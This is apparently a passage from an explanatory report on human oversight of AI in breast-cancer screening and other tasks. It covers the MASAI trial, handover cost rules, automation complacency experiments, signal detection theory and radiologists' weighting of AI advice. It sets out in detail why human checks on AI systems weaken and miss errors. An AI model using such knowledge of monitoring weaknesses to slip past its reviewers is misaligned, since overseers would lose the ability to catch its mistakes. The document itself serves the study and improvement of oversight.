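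The rule is most useful for dividing cases into groups. Suppose the machine is wrong in 1% of the easy cases, which make up 80% of the total, and in 11% of the hard ones. Its average error rate is 3%, so the rule seems to assign it every case, at an average cost of 30. But if the expert is wrong in 3% of both kinds, giving her the hard cases halves the average cost to 15, with 8 coming from the machine's cases and 7 from hers. Even if she is wrong in 9% of the hard cases, she should still have them, because each costs 95 when she handles it and 110 when the machine does.

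To apply the rule, a screening service must estimate the rates of missed cancers and needless recalls separately, because their costs are very different, and then add the two expected costs. It also needs fairly precise error rates. If a machine makes 32 mistakes in 1,000 test cases, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.1% to 4.3%, a range that includes values on both sides of the threshold. Finally, *h* must describe the expert as she will actually work, so her unaided error rate is the wrong figure if she will see the machine's output first.

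The formula also leaves out the value of having someone who can answer for the result. A service that values a radiologist's answerability at 15 per case could include it, which would change the threshold to 3% + (5 − 15)/1,000, or 2%. Many people will dislike putting a price on this, but a service already accepts one, perhaps without calculating it, when it pays a radiologist to decide cases that the machine decides better.

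### What it costs to have a person read everything

The handover rule compares the machine with an expert who decides in its place. If a law or hospital policy requires a person to read every case, the expert will often be checking the machine's decision instead. Her reading then has to prevent enough errors to justify the effort.

Suppose the machine is wrong in 1% of the cases it would close alone, each error costs 1,000, and having a person review a case costs 5. Without review, 10,000 cases produce 100 errors, which cost 100,000. Reviewing every case costs 50,000. If the reviewers correct 60 errors but also overturn 20 correct results, 60 errors remain and the total cost is 110,000. Review then prevents a net 40 errors at 1,250 each, which is slightly too much if an error costs 1,000 but well worth it if an error costs 5,000. If the reviewers approve whatever they see, review still costs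 50,000 but prevents no errors. When an error costs 1,000 and the machine's error rate is below 0.5%, even perfect review costs more than it saves.

The strongest argument for having a person read every case is that a machine's error rate can change suddenly. If an update raises it from 1% to 20%, a reviewer has a chance to stop each mistake before it reaches a patient, while a service that clears cases unread may not notice the change for months. The service can get much of this warning for less money by reading a random 5% of the cleared cases. This would cost 2,500, and the sample would contain about 5 errors before the update and about 100 after it. However, sampling does not protect women whose mammograms are not in the sample.

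Reading every case also doesn't guarantee that anyone will report a problem with the AI. Few of the physicians in the heart-sound experiment mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable.

Compulsory review also gets harder as machines produce more. Amazon has reportedly said that junior and mid-level software engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes, according to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. If the senior engineers' hours don't grow with the number of changes, the company avoids spending more on wages, but the checks become weaker.

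### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

In standard screening in Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could make the second radiologist unnecessary for most women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI, and they later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the AI group, the software sorted examinations by risk score, sending each to one radiologist or two, and advised the radiologists by marking suspicious findings.

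The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The readers missed some of these cancers, and others grew too quickly for anyone to have seen them in time. The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the numbers of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

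| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, allowing a rate of interval cancers up to 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the new method passed by a small margin. Lund University's heading, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the count but stronger than the evidence, because a difference of 11 cancers among 106,000 women could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48)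 or of more aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively.

The evidence on sensitivity is firmer, since a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The percentages imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, which fits the 29% increase that Lund University reports. So screening with AI found nearly 80 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused the woman any problems. The gain in sensitivity was in invasive cancers, the kind that can spread, so finding them early is more likely to be worthwhile. The next screening rounds would provide better evidence than this one.

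Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Going from two readers to one for every mammogram would cut it by 50%, the most possible if a person still looks at each one. If workload means the number of readings, about one examination in eight still went to two radiologists.

For a service that now uses two readers, this is strong evidence in favour of the whole package, but it does not measure complacency. Suppose two radiologists working without the software would detect cancer in 74 of 100 women who have it. With the software, they find 12 more cases but overlook 5 of the original 74 because the software left them unmarked. The service has improved even though its radiologists have become complacent, and the total of 81 is the same as if the software had helped them find 7 more cases and caused them to miss none. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers would need to have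 radiologists read some of the same mammograms without the software, or plant known errors in its output. A trial that recruited for 20 months also can't show how radiologists will read after ten years with the software.

In MASAI, radiologists using AI did no worse than radiologists without it, which meets one of the two tests of successful oversight. The study had no group in which the software decided alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the machine.

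### Choosing a design from limited data

Comparing two ways of dividing the work took more than 100,000 women and over four years, and a service could choose among dozens. Earlier studies have mostly tested whether a particular combination of people and AI beats either working alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues did in a 2024 meta-analysis. Those studies tested systems that are now out of date, and such comparisons don't show which untried design is best.

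*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) offers a way to predict how untested designs would perform. It applies to questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true. The AI's probabilities must be calibrated, so that 70% of the statements it gives a 70% chance of being true are true. The researchers show people these probabilities and measure how often they answer correctly. This produces a curve, *V*(*x*), which gives people's accuracy when the AI gives a statement probability *x* of being true.

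If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The designer leaves a case to the AI wherever this accuracy is higher than *V*(*x*). This is the handover rule without counting the expert's time. To count it, the designer would also give the AI the cases where it is less accurate than the expert by no more than *t*/*C*.

The same curve predicts how accurate people will be when they receive vaguer information. If a design shows only "57%" for a group of cases whose probabilities average 57%, people's accuracy on those cases should be *V*(0.57). This assumes that people respond only to the probability shown, regardless of its wording or how much the cases behind the average differ. The shape of the curve then indicates how much detail to show. If it bends upwards, averaging lowers people's accuracy, so they should see the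 exact figure for each case.

The researchers tested the method in 2024 with GPT-4o, then a leading model, and statements from Wikipedia. They recruited 1,501 people online, who each judged whether 30 statements were true while seeing the AI's assessment. Participants could look things up and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They got 73.5% right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI, but their answers sometimes differed from the AI's. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, they were right 62% of the time. When it put the chance below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it.

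Agarwal and colleagues used this curve to predict the accuracy of five designs, and then tried all five on new participants.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its assessment | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its assessment of each case | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
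| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

No prediction was off by more than 1.6 percentage points. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also slightly easier for them.

In this experiment, requiring people to decide every case would have lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and more than doubled their work, from about 20 seconds per statement to 45, averaged over all the statements. If people must decide every case, showing them the AI's assessment helps. It added 3.5 points here. But once the AI was handling the cases it was confident about, its advice on the rest added only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. People gave the AI's advice too little weight when it was confident, as radiologists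 had in an earlier experiment, and its advice contained little useful information when it was unsure.

These accuracy figures are for a 2024 model. The researchers have since estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. They did not need to recruit anyone new, because they could reuse the curve for people and replace only the AI's assessments. The best design still sends a substantial share of statements to people, though a much smaller one than before. But it is barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything, so the case for keeping people in this task would now have to rest mostly on reasons other than accuracy.

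That conclusion can't be assumed to hold for radiologists. The participants were members of the public, and they couldn't examine a patient or phone a colleague. The answer key was also imperfect. When the researchers reviewed 50 statements, they disagreed with three labels and couldn't settle three more. The method also doesn't cover using the machine as a second reader, where people answer first and the system then combines their answer with its own. This omission matters little for these statements, because the researchers estimated that the best possible combination of the two would have reached 75.3%. It could matter much more where the expert knows a lot that the machine doesn't.

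A hospital could still borrow the procedure. It would show radiologists the software's calibrated scores on mammograms whose outcomes it already knows, plot the radiologists' errors against the score, choose a design and test it in practice. The main difficulty would be that cancer is rare. If 60 women in 10,000 have it, a sample of 1,000 mammograms contains about six cancers, far too few to plot how the rate of missed cancers changes with the score. The hospital could add more cancers to the sample, but it would then have to recalibrate the scores for that sample, and radiologists who know that cancer is common in a test may look harder than they do in routine screening.

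## Why attention lapses when people check a reliable system

Radiologists may look harder in a test than on an ordinary day because careful looking takes time, and on an ordinary day they have other work to do. Psychologists attribute much of automation complacency to divided attention. A person with several tasks looks least often at the one that seldom goes wrong.

An auditor, for example, might have time for 100 extra checks a week. Mistakes appear in one in 20 of the expense claims that staff fill in by hand, but in only one in 1,000 of the payments that software has already cleared. She would find about five mistakes in a week of checking claims, but would need about ten weeks of checking payments to find one. Unless a bad payment costs at least 50 times as much as a bad claim, she should spend all her checks on claims. Few people would call that careless, but it leaves nobody checking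 the payments, so she won't know if the software develops a fault.

### Bainbridge on watching for rare faults

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers usually left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, so somebody had to watch for them. As quoted in a 2020 commentary also titled *Ironies of automation*, Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments going back to 1950, which showed that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is humanly impossible. An alarm can take over this monitoring, but then somebody has to do the same kind of monitoring to notice when the alarm stops working.

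The commentary applies Bainbridge's argument to drivers who must take over from a self-driving car in an emergency. The argument applies less directly to radiologists, because they must make a decision about every mammogram and only the machine's mistakes are rare. The half-hour limit on attention therefore doesn't apply to them as it stands. A manager who watches a dashboard in case the software goes wrong has the job most like that of the operator Bainbridge describes.

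### The flight-simulator experiments

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured complacency directly. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions for some participants, either high or low, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

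After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. For some of them the constant routine was a poor one, so steadiness seems to matter as well as quality. When monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They could evidently see the failures, but missed them when they also had to fly.

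People's attention can lapse even when they aren't lazy. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer model, built from simple connected units, that reproduces both the basic complacency effect and the effect of changing reliability. Laziness plays no part in the model, but reproducing a pattern doesn't prove that people's attention works the same way.

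The 1993 experiment compared different levels of automation, whereas Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Over eight short flights, 100 events required them to press a button. Half the students had an aid that announced the events and told them what to press, but it missed six events and gave the wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges never were.

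| Average number of events handled correctly | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" comes from subtracting the other figures from the total. For the unannounced events, any response counted as correct.)

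The students without the aid missed almost none of the six unannounced events, so the events were easy to notice. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six on average, an omission error rate of about 40%. They also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at a gauge would have shown that each was wrong.

In the 1999 experiment, students with the aid did better over all 100 events than students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid didn't fail, and about 6 fewer on the twelve where it did. Skitka and colleagues summarised the experiment by saying that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of those twelve events but not of all 100. The gain and the loss would cancel out if a mistake on one of the twelve were about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on one of the others.

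The students thought the aid was less reliable than it was. They guessed that it failed to announce about 19% of events, but the actual figure was 6%. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This fits the idea that they had stopped treating those tasks as their own.

The students with the aid followed the target no better than the students without one, and found the work no easier. This is hard to square with the simplest attentional explanation, because any attention they took away from the gauges should have gone somewhere else. They may have used it to respond to the events the aid announced, which they did handle better, but the experiment can't confirm that.

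Skitka also tested some remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some heard only that they could check the aid's instructions, some heard that they must, and some learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. The students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and none of the remedies made a detectable difference. Learning about the two errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 of six with the ordinary training to 2.59, but working in pairs and seeing the word "Verify" had no detectable effect on them. However, the second person in each pair had multiplication problems to solve, so neither person was free just to watch.

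A likely reason for the difference is that a wrong instruction reminds trained people to check it, while they get no such reminder when the aid fails to give an alert. If so, briefing radiologists on automation bias, as the AI Act encourages, may help them dismiss harmless spots that the software marks more than it helps them find cancers that the software misses.

### One account of complacency and bias

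Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this research and argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. A person who seldom looks at the gauges and a person who accepts an instruction without looking at them have both failed to attend to the same evidence. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. Skitka's trained students made fewer commission errors, but they still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions.

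The aids in these experiments were far simpler than a current AI system, and students did much of the flying. The results are better evidence about people than about today's machines, although a gauge in its red zone is much easier to interpret than a shadow on a mammogram. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies and observed that research on automation bias in modern AI workplaces was still limited.

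### Telling an error from a correct output

A reviewer can also miss an error that she has looked at, either because she couldn't tell it from a correct output or because she had a slight suspicion that she thought too weak to act on. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates these two reasons.

Suppose that each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, because some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. In the standard version of the theory, the suspicion in each group follows a normal curve, and both curves have the same width. The reviewer raises a query whenever her suspicion passes a certain level, called the criterion. Her hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that she queries, and her false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that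 she queries. Her sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For instance, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(5%) is −1.64. *d′* is the distance between the centres of the two curves. When *d′* is 0, the reviewer can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones at all.

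Suppose she checks 10,000 outputs, of which 1%, or 100, are wrong. She catches 80% of the wrong ones and queries 5% of the 9,900 correct ones. That makes 80 catches and 495 false queries, and her sensitivity, *d′*, is 2.49 (0.84 + 1.64, allowing for rounding). Her colleagues complain that six out of every seven queries waste their time, so she decides to query only when she is surer. If she cuts false queries to 1% of correct outputs and her sensitivity stays the same, *z*(hit rate) falls to 2.49 − 2.33, or 0.16, which means she catches about 56% of the wrong outputs.

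Another reviewer keeps the original criterion but skips every second output, so she queries half as many wrong outputs and half as many correct ones.

| | False queries | Errors caught | Errors missed | *d′* over all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, original criterion | 495 | 80 | 20 | 2.49 |
| Reads everything, stricter criterion | 99 | about 56 | about 44 | 2.49 |
| Reads half, original criterion | about 248 | 40 | 60 | 1.71 |

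The stricter reviewer is as good as before at telling errors from correct outputs, yet she misses more than twice as many errors. She misses about 24 more and makes 396 fewer false queries, so the change is worthwhile only if a missed error is less than about 17 times as bad as a false query. That seems very unlikely when the error is a missed cancer.

The reviewer who skips half the outputs catches 40 errors and raises 248 false queries. A reviewer who read everything and raised the same number of false queries would catch about 70 errors. A manager who counts only queries couldn't tell the two reviewers apart. He would need to know how many of the outputs were wrong, which in ordinary work he usually doesn't.

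*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using this theory to study how people oversee AI. It gave examples of how features of the task, the system and the person can affect sensitivity or the criterion. It also applied the theory to unfair outputs, where somebody must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which queries are hits. The theory is also useful for testing designs. In two online experiments, *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* used it to measure how well people checked information that an AI had extracted. What people learned beforehand and how the screen presented the information both significantly affected their ability to detect errors.

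### Why rare errors are easier to miss

In laboratory searches, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is probably partly because they demand stronger evidence before deciding that an item is a target. Doing so makes sense, because when almost everything a person sees is harmless, a slightly odd item is probably harmless too.

The same logic applies to someone who checks a machine that improves. The first reviewer above, who catches 80 of the 100 errors, is using the best criterion if a missed error is about 36 times as bad as a false query. If a better version of the software reduces its error rate from 1% to 0.1%, while her sensitivity and how bad each mistake is stay the same, the best criterion becomes much stricter. She should then query about 0.5% of the correct outputs, and she will catch only about 46% of the wrong ones.

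The software now makes ten errors in 10,000 outputs, and she misses between five and six of them, compared with 20 before. Patients are safer, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the software. The share of errors she catches has fallen by almost half, even though her attention has not lapsed. A service that still expects her to catch 80% of errors, as she did with the old software, will overestimate its protection.

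Software also makes targets rarer in the places it doesn't mark. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, and the software marks something on 1,000 mammograms, including 54 of the 60. Among the 9,000 unmarked mammograms there are six cancers, or one in 1,500, compared with one in 167 in the whole group. A radiologist who has learned this from experience will have even less expectation of finding cancer in an unmarked mammogram.

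These findings apply only partly to checking AI. A searcher in the laboratory usually knows what the target looks like, but a wrong AI output may be a fluent sentence in a draft report with nothing odd about it, which probably makes checking harder. However, AI errors are not spread evenly across cases. If the software marks some outputs as low-confidence, and those outputs are in fact wrong more often, a reviewer can look at a group in which errors are fairly common. Radiologists were also looking for rare cancers long before they had software, and AI makes it rarer still for them to find something the software has not.

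Errors may be hardest to catch when neither the person nor the machine is looking for them. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had added. In another study, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists who had to rule out melanoma missed signs of iron toxicity.

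Shin tested AI models for a similar weakness with 64 written radiology cases, each of which included a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked to report every significant finding, four models reported nearly all the dangerous ones. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned the dangerous finding in only 8% to 53% of cases. GPT-4o did no better than its smaller version.

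A radiologist who asked only about the nodule would therefore receive a good answer with no sign that anything was missing, and she would be focused on the nodule too. Shin tested no radiologists, so it is only a prediction that these two effects would compound. The cases were artificial, other AI models judged the answers, and newer models have since replaced all four models tested. Shin also found that one flagship model largely resisted the effect. In a smaller test of 24 cases, a second AI process with open-ended instructions restored every omitted finding, so a service may be able to reduce this risk without relying on the radiologist's vigilance.

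### The heart-sound experiment

Divided attention and rare errors do not fully explain poor checking. The physicians who classified heart sounds with an AI's help for Schlicker and colleagues had no second task to distract them, and errors were common, with the AI wrong on four of ten recordings by the second block. Their accuracy still fell from 81% to 58% as the AI's fell from 90% to 0%.

The researchers told the 48 physicians that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, then randomly assigned half of them to see each recommendation before listening to the recording. The other 24 first had to listen, classify the recording and rate their confidence. They could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. This is an example of cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers think before they accept an output. The researchers expected it to help people reject wrong recommendations.

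Judging first didn't improve performance overall, and in the last block the group that did so got 52% right, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI first. The researchers found that the difference between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks. But the groups were small and individual scores varied widely. A rough calculation from that spread suggests that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the last block about 9% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that judging first didn't solve the problem here, but only weak evidence that it does harm. Cognitive forcing may work better on the different tasks used in other trials.

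That group's first judgements did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so it is unlikely that the physicians simply got tired or that the later recordings were harder. But they did worse after they saw the recommendation. A lapse of attention doesn't explain that very well, because they had already listened to the recording and formed a view.

The physicians' confidence in their first judgements is a better clue. It fell from block to block, although their accuracy held up. Their trust in the AI also fell, but more slowly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale where 3 is neutral. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the claim of 96% accuracy led the physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

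Such doubt would have been reasonable at the start. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time on her own, believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their mistakes are independent. She would then expect to be wrong when the AI is right in 24% of cases (25% × 96%), and right when the AI is wrong in 3% (75% × 4%). The AI would therefore be right in eight out of nine disagreements, so she should usually defer to it.

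A physician should expect to disagree with a 96% accurate AI only about three times in ten. When the AI was always wrong, she would disagree with it whenever she was right, or seven to eight times in ten. If the AI were 96% accurate, seven or more disagreements in ten would occur in fewer than one in 100 blocks. A physician who kept count would therefore have had good reason to stop trusting the AI, even though nobody told her which answers were correct. The middle blocks gave much weaker evidence, with about four or five disagreements in ten.

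Few physicians seem to have reasoned this way. Six mentioned the decline without prompting, three from each group. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, only 18 of the 48 said it had become less reliable. The physicians had an extra clue in the last block, where the picture on the screen and the sound came from different recordings.

That clue also makes the last block harder to interpret, since Schlicker and colleagues can't separate the effect of the wrong recommendations from that of the mismatch. They also can't rule out an effect of order, because the blocks always came in the same order. Real malfunctions may come and go, and people in a clinic would face fatigue and time pressure, but they would have other information about the patient to compare with the recommendation.

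The sample is another limitation, since only 11 of the 48 participants were experienced physicians; 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were doctors in training. Nearly half reported no professional experience, and few had listened to digital heart recordings before. Allowing for experience did not change the results, but with so few experienced physicians the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The results therefore don't show whether cardiologists would do as badly.

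### A fault or a reasonable saving of effort?

Some lapses are a sensible use of limited attention. The auditor who checked hand-written claims found more mistakes than she would have found among the cleared payments, and the students with an imperfect aid handled more events correctly than the students without one. A reviewer who examined every output as if she had never seen the software succeed would lose most of the time it could save her.

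The argument holds only if the reviewer weighs the right consequences. She notices the time a check takes immediately, but the patient bears most of the harm from a missed cancer, so spending less time on the check can make sense for her and still be bad for the patient. The hospital may also have set a caseload that leaves her no time for a fuller check. If a service employs her specifically as an independent check, the machine's good record doesn't justify skipping that check, because the service is already relying on both her and the machine.

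A reviewer also needs to know the machine's current error rate, which is harder to detect when she reads fewer outputs. Suppose the rate rises from 1% to 5%. If she reads all of the next 1,000 outputs and catches 80% of the errors, she will find about 40 where she used to find 8, which is hard to overlook. If she reads only 50, she will find about two where she used to find none or one, and she may well put that down to bad luck. She began reading less because the machine had a good record, but reading less also makes her slower to notice when that record worsens.

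How much a person is to blame for a lapse may also depend on what she did with the evidence. The 2026 article *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which a person follows the system without consulting readily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which she follows it despite knowing of that evidence. It compares the weak form to complacency and associates it with negligence. Negligence seems a fair charge against Skitka's students, who had reliable gauges on the screen in front of them. It would be a harsh charge against someone whose attention lapsed because her employer gave her three jobs at once, since practice and instructions do so little to prevent such lapses.

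The physicians who judged first had already listened to the recording, so they don't fit the weak form. They are closer to the strong form, but their only evidence was their own impression of a heart sound, and they had been told that the machine was nearly always right. Getting a reviewer to look at the evidence therefore solves only part of the problem, because the machine's answer can change how she interprets evidence she has already examined. This also happened in an experiment that gave radiologists false suggestions about mammograms.

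## How a machine's answer changes an expert's judgement

In the mammogram experiment, published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which didn't exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to earn the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

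| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. The figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion, so part of each gap comes from the help that a correct suggestion gives. Clinical software is also wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. Although the experiment didn't test a real product, it is good evidence that a radiologist can look directly at a mammogram and still adopt a wrong grade.

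### Starting point, search and evidence

A visible answer can affect an attentive person in several ways. One is anchoring, the tendency of an initial figure to pull the final judgement towards it. A radiologist who sees "category 4" may ask whether 4 is right instead of asking which category fits. If she then adjusts downwards until she reaches a category she can accept, she may stop at 3 when she would have chosen 2 on her own.

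The machine's answer can also direct an expert's search. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The readers knew they were looking for cancer, but for cancers the AI had left unmarked, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Their eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

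Finally, the machine's answer is evidence about the patient. If a system is usually right, the radiologist ought to shift her judgement towards its answer. Sometimes this will lead her from a right answer to a wrong one, as good advice from a colleague occasionally does. A wrong result therefore doesn't prove that she used the machine badly. To judge that, one needs to know how far she should have shifted.

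### How far an answer should move her

Probability theory provides a benchmark, which is easiest to state in odds. Odds of 4 to 1 mean that something is four times as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 80%. The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more often it turns up when the disease is present than when it is absent. The benchmark is then

final odds = prior odds × strength of her own evidence × strength of the machine's evidence.

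Suppose the odds of disease are 1 to 1 before anyone looks at the scan. The radiologist sees a shadow of strength 4, and the machine independently gives a warning of strength 4. The final odds are 1 × 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, so she should be 94% confident that the patient has the disease.

But the same shadow may have caused the machine's warning. If the machine's answer depends entirely on what she has already seen, it adds no new evidence and its strength is 1. The final odds are then 4 to 1, so she should be 80% confident. The last term in the formula must therefore be the strength of what the machine adds to her own reading. Real cases usually fall between these extremes, because she and the machine examine the same scan but detect partly different things.

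The prior odds matter too. If 60 women in 10,000 have cancer, two independent signals that each multiply the odds by 4 raise the probability to only about 9%. A radiologist who forgot how rare cancer is would greatly overestimate that probability, even if she combined the two signals correctly.

When the expert and the machine disagree, the same formula shows which conclusion is more likely. Suppose the prior odds of disease are even, her evidence is 4 times as common in patients with the disease as in healthy ones, and the machine's independent answer is 20 times as common in healthy patients. The final odds of disease are then 4 to 20, or 1 to 5. She should accept that the patient is probably healthy, although one in six such patients will have the disease.

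### Radiologists who gave the machine too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and gave a probability for each possible finding. Sometimes they had only the X-ray. At other times they also had the patient's clinical history, probabilities from AI software, or both. No definitive test exists for most of these findings, so the researchers took the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer and compared the radiologists' answers with it.

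The software distinguished between patients with and without a finding better than 78% of the radiologists did. Yet seeing its probabilities did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though it narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the software's by about 18%. They also took 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, which the software was not given, reduced their average error by 4%.

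To find out why, the researchers compared the probabilities that the same radiologist gave for the same X-ray with and without the software, then estimated how much weight radiologists gave to their own reading and to the software's answer. A weight of 1 means using the full strength of the evidence, and a weight of 0 means ignoring it. (Mathematically, the weight is an exponent applied to that strength.) The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the software's answer 0.26, so they clearly under-relied on the software. Distrust doesn't seem to explain this, because in a survey afterwards only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

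The radiologists also made a second mistake. In the model that best fitted their answers, they treated the software's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. With even prior odds and two signals of strength 4, a radiologist who used these weights would be 83% confident, well below the 94% that is correct if the signals are independent but slightly above the 80% that is correct if the machine adds nothing. The two mistakes can therefore partly cancel out.

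A radiologist may give the machine's answer too little weight, and she may also mistake it for an independent opinion. These two mistakes don't always cancel out. If she makes only the first, she still adjusts her judgement in the right direction, so the answer can't make her decisions worse on balance. If she also makes the second, she may adjust it in the wrong direction, and the software can then do harm.

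For example, suppose that 10% of all patients have a certain finding, but a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 50% because of a shadow on the lung. Software that also takes the shadow into account estimates 30%. Suppose that of 100 patients who look like this one to her, 50 have the finding, and that the software gives about 30% to 10 of those 50 and to 20 of the other 50. Only 10 of the 30 patients with that estimate have the finding, so her probability should fall from 50% to 33%. If she instead treats the software as independent and uses the weights that the researchers estimated, her probability rises to about 59%, because 30% is three times the usual rate.

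When the software gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own estimate on average, although the best combination of the software's estimate and their own judgement would have lowered it. The software made them less accurate when it was uncertain and more accurate when it was confident that a finding was absent. These effects cancelled out, so the software brought no benefit on average. Results also differed between radiologists, 48% of whom did better with the software.

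Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training or experience can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the software alone. Radiologists who used the evidence ideally would work with the software much more often. Their recommendation is based on how radiologists used one program, first described in 2019, for two kinds of finding. Better software would give uncertain answers in a different share of cases, which might change the average result. Radiologists' tendency to count the same evidence twice is less likely to disappear with a new version, because they and the software will still be using the same X-ray.

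### Physicians trained to use AI

The radiologists in Dratsch's study readily adopted wrong answers, while these radiologists gave good answers too little weight. More recent experiments, mostly with real AI systems, show that the same group can make both errors.

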